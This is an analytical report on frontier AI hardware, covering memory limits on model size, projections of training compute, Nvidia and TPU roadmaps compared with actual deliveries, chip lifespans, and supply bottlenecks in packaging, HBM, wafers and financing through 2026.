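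The caps are also less rigid than the table suggests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek served its V3 model, with about 700 billion parameters, on groups of at least 320 chips across 40 servers, placing experts on different servers. Nesov doubted that this would work well for the largest models. Rubin can also store parameters in a new format that takes 3.125 bits each, which would raise its cap from 83 to about 106 trillion parameters (calculation), though Ibarra and colleagues caution that the format isn't automatically more accurate than the 4-bit formats. A lab that needs 8-bit parameters for quality would have half the cap in the table.

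### How large a model labs can train

Large memory is useful only if a lab can train a model big enough to fill it. Nesov estimated training compute from the power a lab might devote to pretraining, the long first stage of training. He assumed three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. For 2027 models he guessed 1 gigawatt of Blackwell chips, which gives 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For 2028 he guessed 3 of the roughly 10 gigawatts a leading lab would have, and for 2031 he guessed 11 of 40 gigawatts.

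The next step is to find the size of model that makes the best use of that compute. For a mixture of experts, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens counts only the active parameters. If the best ratio is r tokens for each active parameter, then

active parameters = √(compute ÷ 6r)

Nesov took r to be 120 for a model with a *sparsity* of 8, meaning eight total parameters for every active one. With his estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, this gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

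For 2028, he assumed a sparsity of 30 and an r of 240. With 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion training tokens. But he assumed only 200 trillion different tokens would be available, which is 4.5 times too few. To compensate, he increased the number of active parameters and the number of passes through the data by the same factor, about 2.1. This gives a model with 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion total parameters.

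| Model year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Best total size for that compute | Memory cap | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | About equal |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion | Memory |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion | Compute |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion | Compute |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion | Compute, at a sparsity of 8 |
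| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | Compute |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 trillion | 1,700–2,900 trillion | Compute |

In 2027, whether compute limits model size still depends on sparsity. At a sparsity of 30, the best model would have 96 trillion parameters, more than Rubin could serve at the target speed. From 2028, even the sparser models can be served at that speed, so Nesov concluded that compute will be the limit from then on.

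He didn't expect cost to keep models smaller, because the cost of a token depends mostly on active parameters and the KV cache. He estimated that a lab could sell the 240-trillion-parameter model at a 70% gross margin for $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Mythos 5.

### Did serving capacity hold back larger models?

If Nesov is right about 2024, labs could have trained much larger models than they could serve well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be an example. It came out before GB200 racks were widely available, and Nesov guessed that it had about 7 trillion parameters. On the eight-chip Blackwell servers that OpenAI might have had instead, a model that size would have needed a pipeline of five servers and produced at most 44 tokens a second.

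Labs also had a simpler reason to keep models small. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the trend after GPT-4 to a surge in demand. When serving is a large part of a model's cost, training a smaller model on more data saves money, even if a bigger one would fit in memory. Patel suggested to Pope that labs had simply been waiting for bigger racks. Pope agreed that these were "a huge unlock" but found it hard to separate their effect from that of better model designs and training data. Outsiders can't settle the question because labs rarely publish the size of their models.

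A shortage of suitable racks delays wide release more than it delays training or use inside the lab. The first racks of a new generation usually arrive several months to a year before most of the rest. A lab can use these early racks for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. It can also offer the model to a few customers at a high price. When the remaining racks arrive, the public may see a sudden jump in model size that happened inside the lab months earlier.

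### Sparsity and data

The 240-trillion figure for 2028 depends more on sparsity than on any chip. If labs stayed at a sparsity of 8, the same compute and data would produce a model with about 75 trillion parameters (calculation), which would fit within Rubin's cap. Labs would then have little need for Rubin Ultra's extra memory, at least for holding parameters. Nesov expected higher sparsity because published experiments suggest that it makes training more efficient. They suggest that training at a sparsity of 8 is equivalent to training a non-sparse model with three times the compute, and that a sparsity of 30 raises this to six times.

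The data shortage makes the 2028 model larger. With unlimited data, it would need about 110 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion, because more of the compute would go into reading new text. Nesov's earlier projection, *Slowdown After 2028*, cites experiments in which repeating data up to five times worked about as well as using new data. His models for 2031 would repeat their data about four times, which is within that range. However, a commenter pointed out that the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, compared with 200 trillion in his projection.

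### Google's chips and a late rack

Labs that use Google's TPUs are not tied to Nvidia's schedule, because Google has long linked many more TPUs into one scale-up system than Nvidia links GPUs. Google and Anthropic began installing Ironwood TPUs at gigawatt scale in 2026, and the smallest Ironwood group, with 256 chips, has about 50 TB of memory. Nesov expects a later design, the TPU 8i, to be widely installed in 2027, with 295 TB per group that can be read in full in 33 milliseconds. By his formula, one group could serve a model of about 295 trillion parameters (calculation), three and a half times Rubin's cap for that year.

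Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Google was selling TPUs to several companies, including Anthropic, and that the leading Claude and Gemini models of the time already ran mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips. Late in 2025, Nesov predicted that without such alternatives OpenAI would trail in model size until 2028 or 2029, apart from briefly catching up in 2026. Dependence on particular chips could therefore cause rivals to advance at different rates instead of holding them to a common pace.

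The caps are also sensitive to problems with a single product. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) covers reports that the rack will arrive more than a year late and that Nvidia has cut Rubin Ultra from four compute chiplets to two. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. If Rubin Ultra has to use the current type of rack, its cap falls from 442 trillion parameters to about 110 trillion. Even in a Kyber rack, the smaller chip would have a cap of about 220 trillion if memory per chiplet stays the same (calculations). In either case, Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model would no longer fit on Nvidia's hardware at the target speed, and memory would again be the tighter limit in 2028. Nesov expected TPUs or other systems to fill most of the gap, perhaps with somewhat lower sparsity.

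### Estimates of training compute that keep falling

The compute projections are the weakest part of the analysis, and Nesov has repeatedly lowered them. In 2025 he projected 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 models and 5 × 10²⁸ for 2028 models. A year later he projected 1.3 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸. In the 2025 projection he assumed that a lab would use OpenAI's entire site in Abilene, Texas, for one training run, but in the later one he assumed only 300 megawatts of a lab's 1 to 2 gigawatts. He can calculate how much compute a site could provide in three months from chip specifications, but he has to assume how much of it a lab will give to one model.

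Nesov lowered his estimates again in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply posted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he guessed that Anthropic's next larger model, planned for 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁷. Part of this fourfold reduction came from his assuming 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, so the implied amount of hardware fell only by half. He also now suspected that the best ratio at a sparsity of 8 was about 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120.

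With these revised numbers, the 2027 model would have about 2 trillion active parameters and 16 trillion in total (calculation). It would fit on a single GB300 rack, so a lab could serve it without waiting for Rubin. Epoch AI counts about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks already sold, which together would draw roughly 7 gigawatts. By the same calculation, a lab could train a model with up to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Nesov's latest guess, and still serve it on pairs of GB200 racks.

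## Chip roadmaps compared with deliveries

For the memory caps, Nesov assumes that each new rack ships in the year Nvidia announced and that labs have installed enough of them about a year later. Nvidia's chips have mostly arrived in the announced year, but its new rack designs have done so less reliably, and gigawatt sites have taken longer than a year.

### From two-year to yearly releases

Nvidia used to release a new data center chip every two years, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It now plans a new product every year.

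| Generation | Announced | First shipments | Volume | First very large cluster | Early frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 2020 | 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022 | None near 100,000 chips | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 |
| H100 | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, with the H200 | 100,000 chips, September 2024 | Inflection-2, November 2023 |
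| Blackwell (GB200, then GB300) | March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 201,000 in the first quarter of sales | About 150,000 chips, October 2025; about 1 gigawatt, mid-2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | August–October 2026 | Over 72,000 a month by December 2026 | None yet | None disclosed |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | | | |
| Feynman | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | | | |

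The volumes through 2024 are estimates by Epoch AI, whose sales record starts in 2022. The last column lists early frontier models whose developers disclosed their chips, so other models may have come first. All three models appeared 14 to 17 months after the chip's first shipments. Labs can start preparing before a chip ships. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, July 2026) described a Rubin rack already running OpenAI workloads at Nvidia.

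Nvidia releases chips every year but introduces a new architecture only every two years, so the large gains in training speed still come every second year and are larger than yearly releases make them look. In the years between, it has mainly added memory. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the GB300 is about as fast as the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic. The new Rubin architecture, by contrast, trains models up to four times as fast as Blackwell, according to Nvidia.

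Other suppliers have moved to yearly releases too. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the AI accelerator arms race* collected their plans in late 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI325X | MI350X, MI355X | MI430X, MI450X | MI500X |
| Google | Trillium | Ironwood | Eighth-generation TPUs | Ninth-generation TPU |
| Amazon | Trainium2 Ultra | Trainium3 | Trainium3 Ultra | Trainium4 |

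Trainium4 and Google's ninth-generation TPU could each arrive in 2027 or 2028. Google's eighth-generation TPU arrived in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, began production shipments of the TPU 8i in its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

The plans were a poorer guide to performance. Tom's Hardware expected no major improvement from the eighth generation, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the TPU 8i matches or surpasses Rubin. Tan has a commercial interest in the chip, but a forecaster who relied on the 2025 expectations would probably have underestimated Google's supply.

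### Which dates slipped

Nvidia's Blackwell chip was delayed by about three months. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, because too many chips were coming out defective. It said volume production would begin in the quarter ending in January 2025. Nvidia shipped the first racks of Blackwell chips, called GB200 racks, in 2024, but cloud customers had little access to them until around spring 2025.

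Rubin arrived in 2026, the year Nvidia had promised two years earlier. There were doubts about it in the middle of that year, partly because each Rubin chip needs eight stacks of a new kind of memory, HBM4, or 576 per rack. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that suppliers expected shipments to rise from the third quarter, and they did. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by late July. It sold $20 billion worth in the next three months, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), matching the company's forecast reported earlier in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

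Sales figures are a better guide to deliveries than Nvidia's announcements, because Nvidia uses the phrase "full production" long before customers have many racks. It described Rubin that way in March 2026, at least four months before the first recorded Rubin sales. In August it announced full production again, this time for Rubin racks combined with Groq chips that speed up inference, according to *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026).

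Nvidia also calls Rubin the fastest production increase in its history. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said on December 1 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. That is at least 216,000 chips a quarter, only slightly more than the 201,000 Blackwell chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in late 2024. Most of the improvement is in each chip's speed and price.

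The longest reported delay is to the Kyber rack, which links 144 Rubin Ultra chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported on July 6, 2026 that the rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, attributes the delay to the midplane, a 78-layer circuit board that connects the computing trays to the network switches behind them. Manufacturers struggle to make it, but connecting the chips with cables instead would take more than 20,000 cables.

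SemiAnalysis also reported problems with the alternatives. Nvidia had planned to put two current racks back to back, but dropped the plan when cloud companies objected to the odd design and the maintenance it would need. Another system joins eight current racks with optical links, and SemiAnalysis expected it to be late or to ship only in small numbers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) had already written in *Nvidia* in March that Nvidia would build few of these systems, mainly for testing.

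Nvidia denied the Kyber delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Taiwanese suppliers said a delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). The chips could ship on time in the current type of rack. But if Nvidia has also halved Rubin Ultra, as SemiAnalysis reported, forecasts of its 2027 chips were wrong by a factor of two within four months of its March roadmap.

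New racks seem riskier than new chips. Blackwell required customers to switch from eight-chip servers to liquid-cooled racks, and deployment was slow. Rubin chips need more power, but they come in the same type of rack and fit into data centers already designed for liquid cooling, and deployment has been quick. Kyber changes the rack again. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Blackwell's first problem was in the chip itself, but forecasters of training compute should be more cautious about years in which the rack changes.

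### From first shipment to large clusters

The delay between a chip's first sales and its first very large cluster has shortened. Nvidia sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022, and the first site with 100,000 of them, xAI's Colossus, opened two years later. For Blackwell, which went on sale in late 2024, the delay was about one year. By October 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had computing power equivalent to 370,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 150,000 Blackwell chips.

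Part of this change comes from demand. In 2022 nobody was trying to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the two years for the H100 include the time labs took to decide they wanted one. By 2024 several companies were building sites before the new chips existed.

Gigawatt sites took longer. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026. Epoch projected that it would have about a million in November 2026, and that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, would pass a million in July 2026. On those projections, gigawatt sites arrive about a year and a half to two years after Blackwell's first shipments. No H100 site reached a gigawatt, so there is no earlier delay to compare with this one.

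Rubin's early rollout was faster than Blackwell's. Nvidia delivered racks to customers a month after making the first production unit. By mid-November, Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Nvidia and Foxconn also plan to sell containers with seven racks already installed. Nvidia says these would cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready.

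Tom's Hardware gives a projected power draw of 1,800 watts per Rubin chip, or about 130 kilowatts for the 72 chips in a rack. The chips in 1,000 racks would draw 130 megawatts, so at December's rate a gigawatt would take up to eight months of Nvidia's entire output (calculation). The time would be somewhat shorter because the rest of each rack also uses power, but many customers are sharing the racks. A gigawatt Rubin site in early 2027 would therefore require much higher output than December's.

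### How long old chips stay in use

Labs keep using older chips after a new generation ships. Epoch AI measured each chip design's frontier lifespan, the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and matched 149 such models to 14 chip designs.

Epoch left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since labs might use it again. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were shorter than that.

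| Chip designs | Number analyzed | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |

Labs also trained more frontier models on the newer designs, an average of 9.3 per design compared with 2.1 for the older ones. Epoch considers the newer group a better guide to the future because labs now train on large numbers of the same chip.

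Five designs are a small sample, and the method has errors in both directions. Labs publish models weeks or months after training them, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. A lab might also return to a chip that Epoch counted as retired, which would make that chip's lifespan too short. Epoch could not identify the hardware for some models, but it found only nine whose hardware might affect the results.

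If chips last 3.9 years and a new architecture arrives every two years, labs will normally have two generations in frontier use at once. Blackwell chips from late 2024 would stay in use until late 2028, around the time Nvidia plans to release Feynman. Most of a lab's chips are still old when a new generation arrives, so its total compute rises by much less than the difference between an old chip and a new one.

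Software also makes the jumps between chip generations more gradual. Much of a new chip's advertised speed depends on number formats with fewer bits, and Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use. A lab that keeps training in the old format gets only part of the improvement when its chips arrive.

Old chips may not keep lasting this long. When power is scarce, an operator can gain a lot by removing old chips and using their electricity for new ones. But when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, operators have a strong reason to keep every chip running.

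### Steps in the sales record

The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia increased production of the H100. It has since grown 2.5-fold a year, an average of 26% per quarter. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how much growth varies around that average when new chips arrive. The table shows these estimates for the two largest suppliers in 2024, in H100-equivalents, and growth rates calculated from them.

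| Quarter of 2024 | Nvidia | Google | Growth in quarterly sales | Growth in total sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 571,000 | 121,000 | 30% | 44% |
| Second | 682,000 | 142,000 | 19% | 36% |
| Third | 832,000 | 183,000 | 23% | 33% |
| Fourth | About 1.2 million | 283,000 | About 47% | About 36% |

With Blackwell's arrival in the fourth quarter, growth in sales doubled from 23% to about 47%. The increase barely shows in the last column. Each quarter's sales are added to everything sold before, so even a large jump changes the growth of the total by only a few percentage points.

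These figures are rough because Epoch AI estimates most of them from companies' revenue and assumed prices. It later found an error in the prices it had used for Nvidia in 2024 and 2025. A wrong price would change the size of the fourth-quarter jump but probably wouldn't remove it, since Blackwell chips are so much faster.

Sales have also begun to shift between generations more quickly. Nvidia still sold more A100s than H100s in the first quarter of 2023, and combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked two years after the H100's launch. Blackwell largely replaced both during 2025. By the end of that year, Blackwell's second version, the B300 used in GB300 racks, provided most of the computing power Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

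A quick switch between chip generations can leave a lull just before the new one arrives, which may explain the statistically insignificant slowdown that Epoch AI saw in 2026. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with a small lull. It rose 18% in the quarter ending in July (Nvidia, 2026). If computing power per dollar stayed the same, Nvidia's sales of computing power also grew 18%, somewhat below the 26% average. Revenue rose another 20% the next quarter, and about a sixth of it came from Rubin, which offers more computing power per dollar.

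### Do other suppliers fill the gaps?

In late 2024, Google's sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, reached volume in the same quarter as Nvidia's Blackwell, and Google's new capacity grew 55% while Nvidia's grew by about 45%. Total supply would grow more smoothly than Nvidia's if Google, Amazon and AMD instead released chips during Nvidia's lulls.

Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch attributes this to a shift to more powerful chips, but the number of chips also rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 70% of the increase and better chips for 30% (calculation). Nvidia's first Rubin sales came at almost the same time. Yearly schedules make such overlaps likely, and the suppliers also depend on the same factories and memory makers.

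Other suppliers have done more to smooth the growth of the largest sites. After Colossus reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, no site with Nvidia's chips set another record until October. In June, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Trainium chips, set a record of 300,000. New Carlisle led again in March 2026 with 690,000 H100-equivalents and, according to Epoch AI, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Since August 2024, the record has doubled about every seven months as sites using Nvidia's and Amazon's chips alternated in the lead.

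An individual lab's steps in compute depend on where it gets its chips. Google designs its own and, according to Epoch AI, owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. OpenAI is following Anthropic in using several suppliers, and Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in 2026. As more labs use several suppliers, a delay at one will slow them less, and it will become harder to predict a lab's next large training run from Nvidia's roadmap alone.

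## Orders and factory capacity

A lab that buys from Nvidia, Google and Amazon still depends on a few factories, because all three companies get wafers and packaging from TSMC and memory from the same three suppliers. Those factories are at full capacity, so a lab's compute in 2027 and 2028 depends largely on orders that chip designers and cloud companies signed in 2026 or earlier.

### How far ahead Nvidia orders

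Nvidia publishes a schedule of the payments it has promised to its suppliers. They came to $279 billion in July 2026, up from $119 billion three months earlier, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By November the total had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia's July schedule looked like this:

| Period | Supply and capacity payments due |
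|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| February 2028 to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

About 96% of the money falls due within two and a half years, which is roughly how far ahead Nvidia now orders. The $92 billion in the first row is more than Nvidia needs for the chips it will sell in those months. Its cost of sales for the period should be about $62 billion, calculated from its latest results and the $130 billion revenue forecast in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Some of the $92 billion probably pays for parts that Nvidia will use later.

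The second row suggests roughly how much of the parts and manufacturing it needed for 2027 Nvidia had already secured. INDmoney reported that in August Nvidia expected revenue to grow about 70% in the year to January 2028. That would bring revenue to roughly $720 billion. If parts and manufacturing still cost a quarter of revenue, Nvidia would need to spend about $180 billion on them, and by July it had contracted for almost half of that (calculation).

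Memory prices rose in 2026, so the number of parts on order grew less than the value of the orders.

### Packaging, memory, wafers and lithography

| Step | Main suppliers | Supply in 2026 | Next additions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Growing faster than wafer output | Part of 13 new plants in Taiwan, plus Arizona | About 18 months (2023 estimate) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sold under long contracts | New plants in 2027 and 2028 | Buyers order up to 2.5 years ahead |
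| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | Short | 3-nanometer plants in 2027 and 2028 | 15–20 months at an existing site, 5–7 years for a new process |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Tight | Next type of machine at TSMC from 2030 | More than a year |

**Packaging** was the first step to run short. In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said packaging was limiting the supply of AI chips and the shortage would last about a year and a half. But in October 2025, TSMC said both wafers and packaging for AI were still very tight and declined to give capacity figures, according to a summary by VectorShift.

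Revenue gives a rough idea of the growth since then. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and in January 2026 the company expected a share in the low teens for the year, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. With total revenue up 44%, packaging revenue would have grown by about 70% (calculation). But the number of finished chips grows more slowly than packaging capacity, because packages are getting larger and each one takes up more of that capacity. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area.

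Memory accounts for most of the jump in Nvidia's commitments. The commitments come mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). Micron had already sold all its 2026 HBM by December 2025, and it expected the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027. Samsung planned to open its next large plant in 2028. Until these plants are running, extra HBM has to come mostly from existing ones, which leaves less capacity for phone and PC memory. Nvidia blamed high memory prices for slower sales of its consumer PC products.

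**Wafers** have the longest lead times. Developing a new process, building the plants and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Adding capacity for an existing process is much quicker. TSMC's next plants for its 3-nanometer process, the one used for Rubin, appear in the transcript of its October call published by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*:

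| 3-nanometer plant | Planned start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further plant | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan plant in October 2026, only 15 to 20 months before its planned start. By comparison, TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. However, TSMC may have started work in Tainan well before the announcement. Strong demand has done little to speed up plants already under construction. In April, Focus Taiwan reported that the second Arizona plant would start in the second half of 2027, and by October TSMC had narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of plan.

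TSMC also expects to more than double capacity for its newer 2-nanometer process in 2027. Meanwhile, it is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, which adds capacity without a new building.

The supply of **lithography machines** has not yet stopped TSMC from expanding. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no equipment bottleneck, but in October it described equipment supply as tight. In 2024 ASML sold just 44 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt the next type, High-NA, until 2030, so its expansion before then depends on machines that ASML already makes in volume.

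### How the tightest step has moved

| Date | Step named as the main limit | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Packaging | TSMC |
| October 2025 | Wafers and packaging | TSMC |
| Late 2025 | HBM | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | Wafers | TSMC |
| August 2026 | Land, power and buildings, described as "the next critical phase" | Nvidia |

The suppliers in this table have an interest in what they say. TSMC can charge more if customers believe that wafers are the scarcest input, and Nvidia was explaining why it had begun to guarantee its customers' leases. The steps also overlap. According to VectorShift, Nvidia's management named power, financing, memory and chip factories as simultaneous constraints in November 2025.

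Packaging plants are relatively cheap and quick to add. TSMC's 2026 budget is $60–64 billion, with 10–20% of it, or about $6–13 billion, for packaging, testing and masks together. It therefore makes sense that packaging caught up first and slower steps became the limit. Forecasts of 2026 chip supply that still relied on packaging capacity would probably have been too high.

TSMC has started to check parts of data center construction that it doesn't control. In October it said it had sent its own staff to inspect the building work and power supply at American data centers, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. It has reason to check, because a new wafer plant would stand partly idle if it opened just as customers ran out of powered buildings.

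### Who gets supply when there isn't enough

Price alone doesn't determine who gets scarce output. TSMC plans years ahead with its customers, so a buyer whose products were in those plans has an advantage over one who only has cash. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that, according to suppliers, TSMC had become more explicit about using its bargaining power. Even Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, has led to talks with TSMC about using its capacity, and TSMC insists on operating any shared plant itself.

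Nvidia pays suppliers early and gives some customers more time to pay, a combination that a smaller chip designer could not easily afford. Between April and July 2026, the average time it waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days because of longer terms on large agreements with creditworthy customers. Partly as a result, its quarterly operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion over the same period.

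Nvidia also helps customers obtain buildings. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years. The site may contain only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of hardware installed there to bring in $150–200 billion, so the guarantee secures its future sales as well as OpenAI's place in the queue.

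The largest deals of 2025 and 2026 cover every major type of chip. The table draws on Epoch AI, Nvidia, INDmoney and Amazon's announcements from late 2025. It also uses Forkast for the second TPU package and Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* for Lambda.

| Buyer | Supplier | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google TPUs, through a financing company | $34.5 billion of debt, over 1 gigawatt | Five-year lease |
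| Anthropic | More TPUs, through a similar company | $36 billion of debt | Still preliminary in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lambda, a cloud company using Nvidia chips | $35 billion | Nvidia reportedly also owns part of Lambda and leases the building |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | Over 1 million chips | By the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB Energy site with Nvidia chips | 4.25 gigawatts | First buildings between February 2028 and January 2029 |
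| OpenAI | Amazon's cloud | $38 billion | Seven years from November 2025 |
| Amazon | Nvidia | 2 million GPUs | Delivery across 2027 and 2028 |

Shipments by Nvidia's rivals did not shrink in 2026, which suggests that Nvidia's memory contracts were not leaving them short of memory that year. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, just after Nvidia's commitments had more than doubled. But most of the memory in those contracts is for later years, so a shortage at Google, Amazon or AMD might not appear until 2027 or 2028.

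### What unlimited money could buy today

Suppose a new lab starts in December 2026 with unlimited money but no chips, contracts or buildings.

**Within six months**, a newcomer's main option would be to rent chips that are already running. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming an H100-equivalent rents for $2 to $4 an hour, that would pay for 0.6 to 1.1 million of them running all quarter. If Epoch AI's latest growth rate of 2.6 times a year has held since 2025, total chip sales should reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so Anthropic's purchase was one or two percent of the stock (calculations). A newcomer willing to pay more could probably rent several times as much. The chips would come from companies with short or expiring contracts, possibly including Anthropic, and would be scattered across many sites.

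**Within twelve months** it could also get new chips, but other buyers have reserved most of the output. At the same growth rate, the industry would sell about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and 5% of that would be 4 million, more than twice what OpenAI used in 2025 (calculation). The most promising sellers are cloud companies such as Amazon, which have both delivery slots and powered buildings. Chips alone would be of limited use, because land, power and buildings are "often two to three years out," Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, according to SiliconANGLE. The new 3-nanometer plants would add little in this period. The Arizona plant starts production in the third quarter, and its chips would then still need to be packaged, assembled into racks and installed.

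**Within twenty-four months** the newcomer could contract for part of the output of plants that open in 2027 and early 2028, and some of its own buildings might be ready. It would still be competing with Nvidia's existing contracts, which run into 2029. It could also take capacity from phones and PCs, but high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Moving all of TSMC's other capacity to high-performance computing would raise output in that segment by less than half, and TSMC could do this only once (calculation).

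So the lab could grow very quickly by taking capacity from other users, while adding almost nothing to the world's supply before 2029. Established labs face the same limit, but they already hold contracts that a newcomer would have to buy out.

### Finance as a lead time

In the construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, lenders pay out the $34.5 billion for TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks are installed, so the payment schedule doesn't add to the delay. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out roughly $24 billion by summer 2027, and the last payments would come more than a year and a half after the announcement.

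The data centers' developers, by contrast, raised the debt before construction began. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to extend the TPU arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That would require about $700 billion at the first deal's cost per gigawatt (calculation).

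Growing revenue makes such sums easier to borrow. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Nvidia is also helping with the financing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs and was working with five large financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

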